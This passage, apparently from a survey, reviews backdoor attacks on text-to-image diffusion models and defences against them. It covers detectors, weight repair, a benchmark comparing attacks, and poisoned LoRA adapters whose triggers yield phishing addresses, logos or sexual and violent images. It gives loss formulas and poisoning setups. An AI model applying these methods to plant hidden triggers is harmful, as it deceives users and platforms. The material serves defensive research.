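Backdoor Sentinel adds almost no computation because it uses noise predictions the model makes anyway. Wang and colleagues report an average of about eight steps per detection. That average probably applies to flagged prompts, since the detector can't clear a prompt until the monitored period ends. The auditor also needs a separate baseline for each guidance scale, because the scale affects the noise predictions.

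### Newer image generators

Detectors that depend on details of the U-Net may not work on newer architectures. Zhai and colleagues couldn't apply T2IShield to Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer. NaviT2I still detected Rickrolling on that model, with an AUROC of 99.9% for whole-prompt targets and 82.8% for style targets.

On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, however, Wang and colleagues found that NaviT2I detected BadT2I patches no better than chance. This is compatible with the Rickrolling result, because Rickrolling changes the text encoder and BadT2I changes the denoiser. Backdoor Sentinel detected the patches with AUROCs of 83% and 92%, but only after its developers replaced noise predictions with step-to-step changes in the latent.

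### Natural-looking triggers

Detectors usually do worse when the trigger is part of the sentence's structure or meaning rather than an odd word. In the NaviT2I tests, accuracy on BadT2I patches was 91% when the trigger was a zero-width space and 79% when it was an ordinary sentence. A method that removes one word at a time works best when a single word causes most of the effect.

The IBA results show that setting the cutoff can be as difficult as finding a signal. T2IShield's simple test had an AUROC of 94%, so it usually ranked triggered prompts as more suspicious than clean ones. Yet its F1 was below 1%, because its fixed cutoff classified nearly all triggered prompts as clean. DAA-S had a higher AUROC but an F1 of only 67%, even though its training data included other IBA triggers. A defender facing a new attack has to set the cutoff without such examples.

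Zhai and colleagues also tried to use a writing style as the trigger for a denoiser backdoor. The backdoor activated on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and on 16.3% of clean ones, so they didn't calculate a detection score. This is evidence that such backdoors are hard to plant in a denoiser with BadT2I's method, but it doesn't show whether NaviT2I would detect one that worked.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that existing detectors become much less reliable against IBA. Their own detector, SET, multiplies the cross-attention scores by several different factors and measures how the output of each attention layer changes. Clean prompts tend to produce small, smooth changes, while triggered prompts tend to produce larger or less regular ones. SET learns the normal range from a small set of clean prompts. Li and colleagues report an average AUROC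 across all their tests 9.1% higher than the best earlier method's, with particularly large gains on natural-looking triggers.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, another recent detector that trains only on clean prompts. NDDL summarises the attention maps, latent and predicted noise at each step, and trains a small network to predict how this summary will change. A large prediction error is a sign of a backdoor. To find the trigger, NDDL tries replacing each word with several words that carry little meaning and checks which replacement lowers the error most.

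Their analysis also indicates when such a method can fail. Let η be the largest error the predictor makes on normal generation and δ the size of the disturbance a trigger causes. The prediction error is at most η for a clean prompt and at least δ − η for a triggered one. Detection is therefore guaranteed only if δ is more than twice η, and a trigger with a subtler effect may look like normal variation. Li and colleagues report good results on attacks in the text encoder, the denoiser and a LoRA adapter. One of their triggers is a full sentence, but none uses sentence structure as the trigger, as IBA does.

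Attackers could also train a backdoor to avoid a known detector. The papers on NaviT2I, Dynamic Attention Analysis and Backdoor Sentinel each report testing such attacks against their own methods. Hiding the signal generally made the backdoor less reliable or damaged the pictures. When EvilEdit was trained to avoid Dynamic Attention Analysis, for example, its success rate fell from 80% to 56%, while the AUROC of DAA-S fell only from 86% to 83%. These results are encouraging, but an independent attacker might find a better method than the defenders did.

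### Repairing the weights

Blocking triggered prompts leaves the backdoor in the model. To remove it, T2IShield first searches for the trigger by splitting a flagged prompt in half and generating a picture from each half. If one half still produces a picture similar to the full prompt's, the search continues in that half until a single token is left. If neither does, T2IShield treats the prompt as a false alarm. The search had an F1 of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3080. It is likely to fail if the trigger needs several words together, since splitting the prompt can separate them.

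T2IShield then edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two existing editing methods on 16 triggers they already knew. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, cut the average ASR from 97% to 1% in about a minute per trigger. UCE, which edits the denoiser's cross-attention layers, took five seconds but left the ASR at 20% and did not bring the pictures any closer to normal.

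ReFACT also worked on VillanDiffusion, even though that backdoor is in the denoiser, probably because the edited text encoder no longer produces the vectors the denoiser had learned to respond to. The average CLIP similarity between repaired and normal pictures was 0.80, compared with 0.90 for Rickrolling. The backdoor remains in the denoiser's weights, so installing another text encoder could reactivate it.

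Backdoor Sentinel's repair doesn't require the trigger's identity. It starts with one flagged prompt, and a language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording intact, including any trigger. A clean reference model and the backdoored model then each generate a picture for every version. Fine-tuning combines two losses:

L = ‖ε̂_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε̂_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε̂_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

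Here c is a triggered prompt, and x_ref,t and x_poison,t are noisy versions of the reference model's picture and the backdoored model's picture. The first term is the ordinary denoising loss, which links the triggered prompt to a normal picture. It reverses the attack using a text-image pair, just as the attack used one to plant the backdoor. The second term pushes apart the model's predictions for the two pictures. Training covers only the part of the generation process where the detector found anomalies, and takes about three minutes on an A100 GPU.

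Wang and colleagues compared this repair with ReFACT and UCE. In this table, FID measures how far each model's images are from the clean reference model's images for prompts without a trigger.

| Denoiser backdoor | ASR before repair | ASR, ReFACT | ASR, UCE | ASR, Backdoor Sentinel | FID before repair | FID, Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I patch, zero-width space | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
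| BadT2I patch, sentence trigger | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

ReFACT handled the single-character trigger but not the longer ones, so its 1% result in the T2IShield tests is limited evidence about phrases and sentences. UCE often removed the backdoor but made images from clean prompts much worse, raising their FID to 112 on EvilEdit.

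The average FID for Backdoor Sentinel barely changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, but clean pictures got worse for three of the backdoors and much better for DreamBooth, whose attack had damaged ordinary prompts. The measure also favours the repair, because FID improves as pictures become more like a clean model's, and the repair trains on pictures from a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Someone who downloaded a custom model for its distinctive style would need a separate test of whether the style survives. Wang and colleagues tested three well-known art styles and found that success rates fell by no more than three percentage points, but the original Stable Diffusion could already draw those styles.

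All of these repairs depend on first finding a triggered prompt, so they can't begin if nobody has used the trigger yet or the detector missed it. Searching a model for unknown triggers is much harder, as Zhai and colleagues note, because the number of possible phrases is enormous and the backdoor could be in any of several networks.

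## The attacks compared under one protocol, 2025

The EvilEdit paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and the BadT2I paper reports 65.8% for its dog-to-cat backdoor. Both attacks change the denoiser to swap one animal for another, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the tests differed. EvilEdit was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a single short prompt, and its target was a zebra, which is hard to mistake for the cat in the prompt. BadT2I was tested on version 1.4 with varied MS-COCO captions, and the judge had to tell cats from dogs.

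The papers also used different classifiers to measure success. Lin and colleagues point out that BadT2I trained a separate classifier for each kind of backdoor, while EvilEdit used an existing one whose labels may be finer than the target. A classifier trained on ImageNet, for instance, has labels for many breeds of dog but none for dogs in general. Other papers define success differently. Nightshade's success rate, for example, measures how often the model fails to draw the requested concept.

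Lin and colleagues ran the attacks on the same base models for their BackdoorDM benchmark and used the same judge for most of them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, EvilEdit scored 61.1% and BadT2I's object backdoor 40.3%. EvilEdit still leads, but by 21 points instead of 34. The scores below are from the benchmark's first version, which appeared in February 2025. A revised version appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

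### Attacks and targets

The benchmark covers nine attacks. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and InviBackdoor put the trigger in the starting noise. The other six can put it in the prompt: Rickrolling, BadT2I, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, the personalisation attacks of Huang and colleagues, and BiBadDiff, the mislabelling attack that Pan and colleagues tried on garbage trucks.

Lin and colleagues sort these attacks into five types by target. VillanDiffusion makes the model produce a fixed image. BiBadDiff and one version of BadT2I add a patch, which the benchmark defines to include a faint pattern over the whole picture. Most of the other attacks replace an object, and BadT2I and Rickrolling also have versions that impose a style. Lin and colleagues propose the fifth type, which adds an extra object, and adapted EvilEdit and BadT2I to do this. It is less new than they suggest, since Rickrolling's attribute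 attack could already add a hat or glasses.

They describe the goal of every text-triggered attack with one formula:

L_text = Σ ‖M̂(triggered prompt, ε) − π(M(target prompt, ε))‖²

M is the clean model and M̂ the backdoored one, and both start from the same noise ε. For a style or object backdoor, π leaves the clean model's image unchanged, so the target is the image that model would generate after the attacker adds, deletes or replaces words in the user's prompt. For a patch or a fixed image, π uses an image that the attacker supplies.

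The formula describes the goal of the attacks, but their training losses differ. Rickrolling, for example, compares text embeddings and never generates an image. The formula does separate the source of the target from the network that the attacker changes, which are easy to confuse. BadT2I's style backdoor and Rickrolling's attribute attack both take their target from a text, although BadT2I alters the denoiser and Rickrolling alters the text encoder.

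### How GPT-4o scores a picture

Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o for three scores. They illustrate the scores with a prompt for a furry cat in an orange suitcase and a backdoor that turns pictures black and white.

Clean accuracy measures how well the model follows a prompt without the trigger. In one example, GPT-4o answers five yes-or-no questions about the generated picture: whether it contains a cat, a furry cat, a suitcase and an orange suitcase, and whether the cat is in the suitcase. Four answers are yes, so the picture scores 80%.

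For the ASR, GPT-4o judges only whether the picture generated from the triggered prompt is a black-and-white photo. The preservation success rate (PSR) is based on questions about whether the same picture matches the rest of the prompt. These questions leave out the orange suitcase, presumably because a black-and-white photo can't show its colour.

Clean accuracy and PSR are therefore shares of details, so a model with 80% clean accuracy doesn't necessarily get four pictures in five right. Some details also count more than once. If the suitcase is missing, the picture also fails the questions about the suitcase's colour and whether the cat is inside it.

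Fixed-image targets have no such scores. Lin and colleagues instead measure the mean squared error between the output and the target, so VillanDiffusion, which uses a fixed-image target, can't be ranked against the other attacks even within the benchmark. They also evaluate object swaps with an image classifier, and for several targets they compute CLIP scores, FID and LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look.

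### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The table gives the GPT-4o scores. "Poisoned sample" refers to what the attacker trains on, as described in the original papers.

| Attack | Target | Poisoned sample | Part changed | ASR | PSR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Patch | Text-image pair | Denoiser | 99.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| BiBadDiff | Patch | Text-image pair | Denoiser | 34.1% | 25.7% | 19.5% |
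| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Object | Text-text pair | Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% |
| Textual Inversion | Object | Text-image pair | One new token vector | 88.7% | 30.3% | 84.3% |
| EvilEdit | Object | None | Denoiser | 61.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| DreamBooth | Object | Text-image pair | Denoiser | 51.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| BadT2I | Object | Text-image pair, with a teacher model | Denoiser | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
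| Rickrolling, attribute | Style | Text-text pair | Text encoder | 96.3% | 65.9% | 86.2% |
| BadT2I | Style | Two captions for an ordinary image | Denoiser | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.8% |

Some attacks scored lower in the benchmark than in their original papers and others scored higher, so no single correction converts one set of success rates into the other. EvilEdit and DreamBooth did much worse in the benchmark, and Textual Inversion did somewhat worse. BadT2I's object backdoor fell from 65.8% to 40.3%, but its style backdoors rose from between 60% and 76% to 91.3%. The style backdoors' success rates were close to the object backdoor's in the original paper, but are close to the patch backdoor's in the benchmark.

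An attack can have a high ASR and still lose everything else in the prompt. Rickrolling's whole-prompt attack has the best ASR of the object attacks, but its PSR is only 5.5%, as its design implies. Textual Inversion's PSR of 30.3% is more surprising, because the attack doesn't change the other words' vectors, yet most of what those words describe is missing from the images. The new vector seems to dominate the picture. Huang and colleagues couldn't have seen this in their tests, because their prompts contained almost nothing besides the trigger.

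A high PSR can be misleading as well, because a backdoor that fails to activate leaves the user's picture intact. An attacker cares about preservation in the pictures that do show the target. If the ASR and the PSR cover the same set of pictures, that figure is at least

(PSR − (1 − ASR)) / ASR,

since the failed attempts can't preserve more than 100% of their details. The minimum is about 90% for BadT2I's patch and style backdoors, so these really do combine the target with the requested scene. It is 76% for EvilEdit and only 56% for BadT2I's object backdoor, whose true figure could be anywhere from there to 100%.

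### The pair, the network or the loss?

The benchmark can't compare text-text and text-image pairs for patch or fixed-image targets, because every text-triggered attack it includes with such a target uses text-image pairs. A text encoder can only steer the denoiser toward images it can already generate.

Style attacks give the best comparison between altering the text encoder and altering the denoiser. Rickrolling's attribute attack and BadT2I's style backdoor both define the target with text, and both keep the altered network close to a frozen copy on clean prompts. The encoder attack, Rickrolling, has a slightly higher success rate, 96.3% against 91.3%, but BadT2I leads by 25 points on preservation. Part of that gap may come from Rickrolling's training method, which replaces the word containing the trigger with the style, so a Cyrillic letter in "suitcase" may remove the suitcase from the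 picture.

For objects, text-text pairs scored 96.8% and BadT2I scored 40.3%. The gap isn't decisive, because Rickrolling only has to produce the target, while BadT2I has to swap one animal for another and keep the scene. A fairer test would need an encoder attack that changes only the object, such as the TWIST edit, which wasn't among the nine attacks in the benchmark.

The type of target affects the success rate more than the type of trigger pair or the network being changed. BadT2I's three versions change the same network and use the same kind of protection for clean prompts, yet their success rates range from 40.3% to 99.6%, a much wider gap than the one between Rickrolling and BadT2I on styles.

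Harm to clean output depends mainly on how the attacker protects ordinary prompts. The benchmark has no scores for an unattacked model, but Textual Inversion can stand in for one. Its backdoor can't affect a prompt that doesn't use the dictionary entry it adds, so its clean accuracy of 84.3% should match that of untouched Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least on the prompts for object attacks. Rickrolling's whole-prompt attack, BadT2I's object backdoor and EvilEdit all include a term that penalises changes to normal behaviour, and all three score within 1.3 points of that figure.

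The DreamBooth attack, which lost 13 points, trains on text-image pairs and changes the denoiser, as BadT2I does, but it lacks BadT2I's regularisation loss. It also uses far fewer images, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, the kind of pair is unlikely to explain the damage, because BadT2I uses the same kind and avoids that damage.

BiBadDiff, the other attack with an unchanged loss, had a clean accuracy of 19.5%. Pan and colleagues found almost no loss of quality in their own experiments, but they measured FID on prompts for the objects in their training set. Fine-tuning on a few kinds of object with one-line captions could leave a model able to draw those objects but bad at detailed scenes, a weakness GPT-4o's questions would reveal. Much of the damage may therefore come from the narrow training set. The right control to test this would be a clean model fine-tuned on the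 same pictures.

### What changes on Stable Diffusion 2.0

Lin and colleagues repeated most of the attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which also has a U-Net but a larger text encoder.

| Attack | Target | Part changed | ASR, version 1.5 | ASR, version 2.0 | Clean accuracy, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Object | Text encoder | 96.8% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Rickrolling, attribute | Style | Text encoder | 96.3% | 95.5% | 86.9% |
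| BadT2I | Style | Denoiser | 91.3% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| EvilEdit | Object | Denoiser | 61.1% | 52.6% | 76.6% |
| BadT2I | Object | Denoiser | 40.3% | 8.3% | 85.4% |
| DreamBooth | Object | Denoiser | 51.3% | 4.4% | 71.3% |

The table omits BadT2I's patch backdoor and Textual Inversion. Their published results on version 2.0 have the same ASR (67.7%) and the same PSR (67.09%), although the attacks have little in common. One row is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which.

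Style backdoors in both networks still worked after the change of model, but object swaps in the denoiser mostly did not. DreamBooth still damaged clean output and almost never produced the target. BadT2I's object backdoor had the highest PSR in the benchmark, 92.0%, but its ASR was only 8.3%, so the PSR is almost no evidence of precision. By the formula above, the successful pictures might have preserved as little as 3% of the other details.

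These drops may occur because researchers developed most of the attacks on versions 1.4 and 1.5, and the settings may not suit a different model. They don't prove that version 2.0 is harder to backdoor. For example, Rickrolling scored 0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the TWIST experiments, but its two variants reached 84% and 96% here on version 2.0, which uses the same text encoder.

### Running time

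The benchmark also measures efficiency by running time, the number of poisoned samples and their share of the training set. In the original papers, running time depends more on the method than on the network attacked or the kind of pair. Rickrolling trains the text encoder and DreamBooth trains the denoiser, but both take minutes. Among the other attacks on the denoiser, BadT2I takes hours and EvilEdit takes about a second.

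### Defences

Lin and colleagues include four defences. Two of them, TERD and Elijah, deal with triggers in the starting noise. The other two, Chew and colleagues' random prompt changes and T2IShield's repair method, deal with text triggers. Lin and colleagues publish defence results for object swaps but not for patches or styles.

The T2IShield results can't be used as evidence that the repair worked. The ASR falls to zero for every attack, but so do preservation and clean accuracy. Taken literally, these scores mean that a model that followed 83% of the details in clean prompts would follow none after the repair. Either the edit destroyed the model or something went wrong in the evaluation. An evaluation problem is more likely, because the repaired models in the original T2IShield experiments still produced pictures fairly similar to normal ones.

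The benchmark therefore can't rank the two kinds of pair by how well they resist repair. Chew and colleagues' own tests partly address this question. Their altered prompts stopped Textual Inversion but only weakened VillanDiffusion. Both attacks use text-image pairs, so the location of the backdoor seems to matter more than the kind of pair.

Zhai and colleagues' NaviT2I detector adds 7% to 14% to the time of a normal generation. They found that BadT2I and EvilEdit disturb the network's neurons less than Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion do. BadT2I and EvilEdit also best preserve the rest of the prompt, according to the benchmark's scores. More precise backdoors are probably harder to detect, whichever network they are in, though the benchmark didn't test this.

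### How far to trust the judge

Lin and colleagues didn't check GPT-4o's answers against people's. Using one judge for everything removes a major source of confusion when comparing papers, but GPT-4o may still recognise some targets better than others. A black-and-white photo is easy to identify, but a half-finished swap that gives an animal a dog's body and a cat's ears is harder to classify and could count as a success or a failure.

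If GPT-4o sees the target in a share f of the pictures that lack it, and misses it in a share g of those that have it, a true success rate p will appear as

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

If both error rates were 5%, a true rate of 40% would appear as 41%, which hardly matters, but a backdoor that never worked would appear to succeed 5% of the time. DreamBooth's 4.4% on version 2.0 could therefore come from a backdoor that never worked.

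DreamBooth's ASR was only 4.4%, so GPT-4o can't have reported the target in many pictures that lacked it. The style results can't rule out such errors, because every style backdoor in the tables scored at least 89.8%. Asking GPT-4o the same question about pictures from a clean model would measure the false-positive rate for each target.

Chance variation is a smaller problem. The published success rates are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with about 1,000 pictures per attack. That sample size would give a rate near 50% a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The 25-point gap in preservation between the style attacks is far larger than that and appears on both base models. The five-point gap in their success rates is much less reliable, because a different style or another training run could easily change either rate by that much.

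### Newer models and data-only attackers

Both base models have a U-Net and a single CLIP-type text encoder, so the scores can't be used to predict how the attacks would perform on models with several text encoders, such as Stable Diffusion 3. The denoiser results may not carry over to transformers, since the object attacks were much less effective on one version of the same U-Net design than on the other.

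BiBadDiff is the only attack in the benchmark designed for a data-only attacker. It had an ASR of 34.1% and ruined the model's clean output, but results from a single attack on one base model are not enough to conclude that data-only attackers pose little threat. The benchmark does not include Nightshade, SilentBadDiffusion or Silent Branding. Comparing them fairly would require running each one at several poisoning rates in the same large dataset.

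## Backdoors in shared LoRA adapters, 2026

Most of the attacks in the benchmark alter a text encoder or a denoiser, so the victim must download a large compromised component. Many hobbyists instead keep one base model and add small LoRA adapters for particular styles or subjects. Research published in 2026 showed that a single adapter, or two adapters together, can introduce a backdoor into an otherwise clean model.

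### How an adapter changes a layer

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, credits a developer known as cloneofsimo with first trying it on Stable Diffusion. An adapter's two thin matrices for a layer, A and B, combine with the layer's original weights W as follows:

W′ = W + α · B · A

The user sets the strength α, usually between 0 and 1. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. For an input vector x, the altered layer computes

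W′x = Wx + α · B(Ax),

so A compresses the input to r numbers and B expands those into a correction to the layer's normal output.

Suppose W is a 768 by 768 matrix in the text encoder, with 589,824 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 768 = 6,144 weights each, so the adapter stores 12,288 weights for this layer, 2.1% as many as W. At rank 128 it stores 196,608, a third as many as W.

Adapter files are usually between 2 and 200 MB. A user can load several at once, which adds their corrections together, or merge them into a new adapter and share it. Unloading an adapter restores the base model exactly.

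### Why adapters suit an attacker

The backdoor is only in the adapter, so a checksum of the victim's base model will not detect it. The attacker just has to persuade people to download a small file that does something they want. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one oil-painting adapter has 1.1 million downloads.

An attacker who makes the adapter chooses every training image and the loss, so they don't need to get samples into someone else's dataset. A few poisoned images can also be a large share of the adapter's training set.

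### MasqLoRA: a trigger close to the adapter's subject

*When LoRA Betrays*, from February 2026, presents an attack called MasqLoRA. In its main example, the adapter is supposed to draw a particular kind of car. The attacker trains it on pictures of that car captioned "car" and pictures of a cat captioned "cool car". The poisoned pictures make up 30% of the training set.

MasqLoRA trains adapter weights for both the text encoder and the denoiser. For a poisoned sample, the loss is

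L = (1 + a · t/T) · ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² + λ · [(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²]

The first part is the ordinary denoising loss, with extra weight on the noisiest timesteps, where the model determines a picture's overall layout. The second part moves the text embedding of the trigger ("cool car") towards that of the target ("cat") and away from that of the normal subject ("car"). Here s_p is the cosine similarity between the trigger and target embeddings, and s_n is the cosine similarity between the trigger and normal-subject embeddings. MasqLoRA therefore trains on a text-image pair and a text-text pair at the same time.

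The attack seems to depend mostly on the text-text part. Without it (λ = 0), the attack success rate (ASR) was low. When λ was too large, plain "car" prompts also produced cats.

With cats, dogs and planes as targets, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each target had 5,000 test images, but all came from the prompt "a photo of a cool car". *LoRango* (2026), a later paper on adapters, repeated the attack and reported an ASR of 90% on SDXL. It also tested two models with transformer denoisers, using only 20 images per model, and reported 20% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX.

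The backdoor had little effect on normal use in the tests. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the backdoored adapter's CLIP score for "a photo of a car" was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for a clean adapter. The tests didn't cover "cool" in other phrases, such as "a cool jacket", where the altered embedding might also cause problems.

In another experiment, the adapter offered an art style and the trigger was "high-quality", which many people add to prompts. The targets were six kinds of disturbing or sexual content. Across six styles, 75% to 88% of triggered prompts produced such content.

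The adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 28 million weights, or about 56 MB at two bytes per weight, an ordinary size. *When LoRA Betrays* reports that the training takes few resources but gives neither the number of images nor the training time.

It also argues that ordinary training can't plant this kind of backdoor in an adapter. An adapter trained on the same data with the standard loss had an ASR of only 5.4%. The paper attributes this to a conflict between "car" and "cool car", whose embeddings are so close that a low-rank update can't easily separate them. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar conflict with "beautiful car".

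The problem is probably specific to such triggers. VillanDiffusion had already trained an adapter with ordinary denoising losses and reached 100% with the trigger "latte coffee", though its target was one fixed picture. Silent Branding normally has no trigger, but one variant tied a logo to the phrase "4K, high quality". After standard adapter training with 5% poisoned pictures, the logo appeared in nearly half of the outputs for prompts with that phrase. The comparison in *When LoRA Betrays* also isn't quite even, because the failed adapter had 15 million weights, about half as many as MasqLoRA's.

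### PoisonLoRA: hijacked words and secret functions

Chen and colleagues presented PoisonLoRA at the CCS security conference in November 2026. Both of its attacks start from an adapter that is already popular.

"Concept hijacking" targets ordinary users by making common words trigger the attacker's content. For example, "sportswear" might produce clothes with a Nike logo, while another word might add a phishing address to the picture. The attacker generates a few pictures with a popular adapter, makes copies that include the logo or address, and trains a new adapter on both sets. The training loss keeps the new adapter close to the original on clean prompts, much as BadT2I's regularisation does for a whole denoiser. The phishing attack's success rate rose from under 30% with five training images to nearly 100% with fifteen.

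"Task injection" lets the attacker, and anyone who buys the trigger from them, make the adapter produce sexual or violent images with a password-like string. The adapter works normally for everyone else. The method edits the adapter's key and value matrices directly, as EvilEdit does in a full model, and uses no images.

Both methods also train the adapter to work with different base models and strength settings. At each training step, the program finds a small change to the adapter's weights that would increase the loss, then updates the adapter to perform well despite that change.

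Chen and colleagues tested seven adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, in styles from oil painting to manga line art, and eight popular base models. The table gives results on DreamShaper, the base model they used for training. Each average covers five adapters, with 500 images per adapter. For concept hijacking, the prompts also contained the word that activates the adapter's advertised style.

| Attack | Target | Average ASR | Range |
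|---|---|---|---|
| Concept hijacking | Phishing address | 93% | 86–98% |
| Concept hijacking | Nike logo | 93% | 91–96% |
| Task injection | Sexual images | 89% | 85–99% |
| Task injection | Violent images | 97% | 90–100% |

GPT-4o classified the phishing and logo images, and other vision models classified the sexual and violent ones. People rechecked the images that these models rejected. "Sportswear" could produce a Nike logo even without a backdoor, so the logo result needs a control. The logo appeared in 14% of DreamShaper's pictures without any adapter and in 4% to 11% with clean adapters, so the backdoor accounts for most of the 93%.

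Concept hijacking took 17 to 25 minutes of computing, compared with about 5 for training a clean adapter. Task injection took 17 seconds.

### Strength settings and merging

Lowering an adapter's strength setting can disable its backdoor. At full strength, the phishing backdoor worked at least 98% of the time in three of the adapters. At a strength of 0.8, it still worked 90% of the time in one of them but only 4% in the other two, and at 0.5 it never worked in any of them. The logo backdoor was harder to suppress and still worked 32% to 54% of the time at 0.5. An attacker could compensate by scaling up the adapter's weights before release.

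Chen and colleagues merged an oil-painting adapter that carried the phishing backdoor with a clean adapter. The backdoor was weaker when the clean adapter had more weight in the merge.

| Poisoned to clean | ASR, trigger alone | ASR, trigger and both style words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 83% | 99% |
| 1 : 1 | 76% | 97% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 29% | 73% |

The backdoor was therefore most reliable when people used the merged adapter as its maker intended.

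In a longer test on Civitai, Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with clean ones up to five times in a row. The logo and phishing backdoors still worked in all 100 test images at each reported stage. Chen and colleagues compare this to the spread of a virus, but whether the backdoors survive depends on how people merge the adapters. Averaging two adapters halves the strength of each, so five rounds would leave the poisoned one at about 3% of its original strength. Since the phishing backdoor failed at half strength in three adapters, these merges almost certainly added the clean adapters without scaling down the poisoned one.

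### Tests on Civitai and Liblib

Chen and colleagues also uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and Liblib, a similar Chinese site. The uploads passed both sites' checks, and the sites' own image generators could then run them. The researchers kept the adapters private, so nobody else could use them, and deleted them after the tests. They tried only the logo and phishing backdoors, because sexual or violent images would have broken the sites' rules.

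The paper's abstract gives a success rate of about 100% for both sites. On Civitai, the rate was 94% to 100% across four base models. On Liblib, it was 83% to 100% for the logo and 87% to 93% for the phishing address across five base models. Each figure comes from 100 images.

People who compared pictures from clean and poisoned adapters preferred the poisoned adapter's pictures about half the time, so poisoning seems to have preserved the advertised style. With some sampling methods, the logo appeared in about a quarter of pictures whose prompts didn't contain the trigger, despite the paper's claim of almost no accidental activation.

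Chen and colleagues also published harmless lookalikes to test whether people would download a copy of a popular adapter. The lookalikes gained more than 100 downloads within a day. This is evidence that an unknown uploader can quickly find users, but not that a poisoned adapter would spread through other people's merges. The researchers reported their findings to both sites, which acknowledged the findings but didn't describe any planned fix.

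All of these are researchers' demonstrations. Neither *When LoRA Betrays* nor Chen and colleagues documents a backdoored image adapter released publicly by a real attacker. This lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because ordinary users would have nothing to report if the trigger were secret.

### Checking a single adapter

*When LoRA Betrays* proposes checking an adapter by comparing text embeddings before and after loading it. In the base model, "car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings. A clean adapter changes that similarity only slightly, while MasqLoRA makes it collapse. An auditor could run this comparison on thousands of common words around the adapter's subject without generating any images. But the comparison only works if the backdoor moves the trigger's embedding, so it would miss a backdoored adapter that changes only the denoiser.

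Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a detector that classifies adapters from their weights. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. In its best configurations, it detected every poisoned adapter, including those with unfamiliar targets. Its accuracy was 84% on familiar targets and 78% on unfamiliar ones, so it must have wrongly flagged 16 of the 50 clean adapters in the first case and 22 in the second.

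Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably evade the detector with a new kind of target. Their figures suggest that false alarms are the more immediate problem. They cite 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai each month. If nearly all of those are clean, a false-alarm rate of 32% would flag about 278,000 of them.

They also tried searching for the trigger by testing combinations of words and keeping those that made the adapter's pictures unusually uniform and unlike the base model's. After more than 24 hours on one A800 graphics card, the search hadn't found the exact triggers, but it had found unrelated words that produced fragments of text resembling the phishing address. The search takes too much computing time to run on every upload, but a site could use it on a suspicious adapter. The site would first need to run it on clean adapters to learn what a normal result looks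 like.

### Backdoors split between two components

These checks assume that the whole backdoor is in one file. Jiang, He and colleagues had already split a backdoor between a text encoder and a denoiser in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024). Their attack, CBACT2I, targets developers who assemble a model from components from different makers.

When the prompt contains a trigger, such as a Cyrillic "a", the altered encoder adds an artificial mark to the text embedding. The altered denoiser generates the target when it receives that mark. The backdoor needs both altered parts, because a clean encoder never produces the mark and a clean denoiser hasn't been trained to respond to it. Because the denoiser learns from target images, the attack can produce one particular picture, which an encoder backdoor can't do alone.

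Jiang and colleagues say they place the mark in the first vector of the embedding. But in CLIP's text encoder, each vector depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the first vector can't respond to a trigger later in the prompt. The working attack may have marked the embedding in some other way.

*LoRango*, from September 2026, splits a backdoor between two LoRA adapters, each with a useful function of its own. The presence of the second adapter activates the backdoor, as a trigger word does in other attacks, so the prompt needs no trigger.

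One adapter, called the Signature, adds a faint pattern to the denoiser's internal activations. The other, the Payload, adds two opposing signals that normally cancel out. Its effect on a layer is approximately

R ≈ u · [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)],

where u is the change that leads to the target, φ is a curved function already built into the denoiser, and b is the normal input to that function. The number δ measures how well the Signature's pattern matches the one the Payload responds to. Without the Signature, δ is zero and the two terms cancel. With the right Signature, they no longer do, and the change u takes effect. The adapters' weights simply add together, but their effects on the picture don't, because φ isn't a straight line.

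The table compares the complete backdoors with their separate parts. The CBACT2I figures are for a Van Gogh style.

| Attack | Split between | Trigger in prompt | ASR, both parts | ASR, one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBACT2I, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text encoder and denoiser | Yes | 94% | 5–9% (denoiser only) |
| LoRango, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Two adapters | No | 97.9% | 3.8% and 4.6% |
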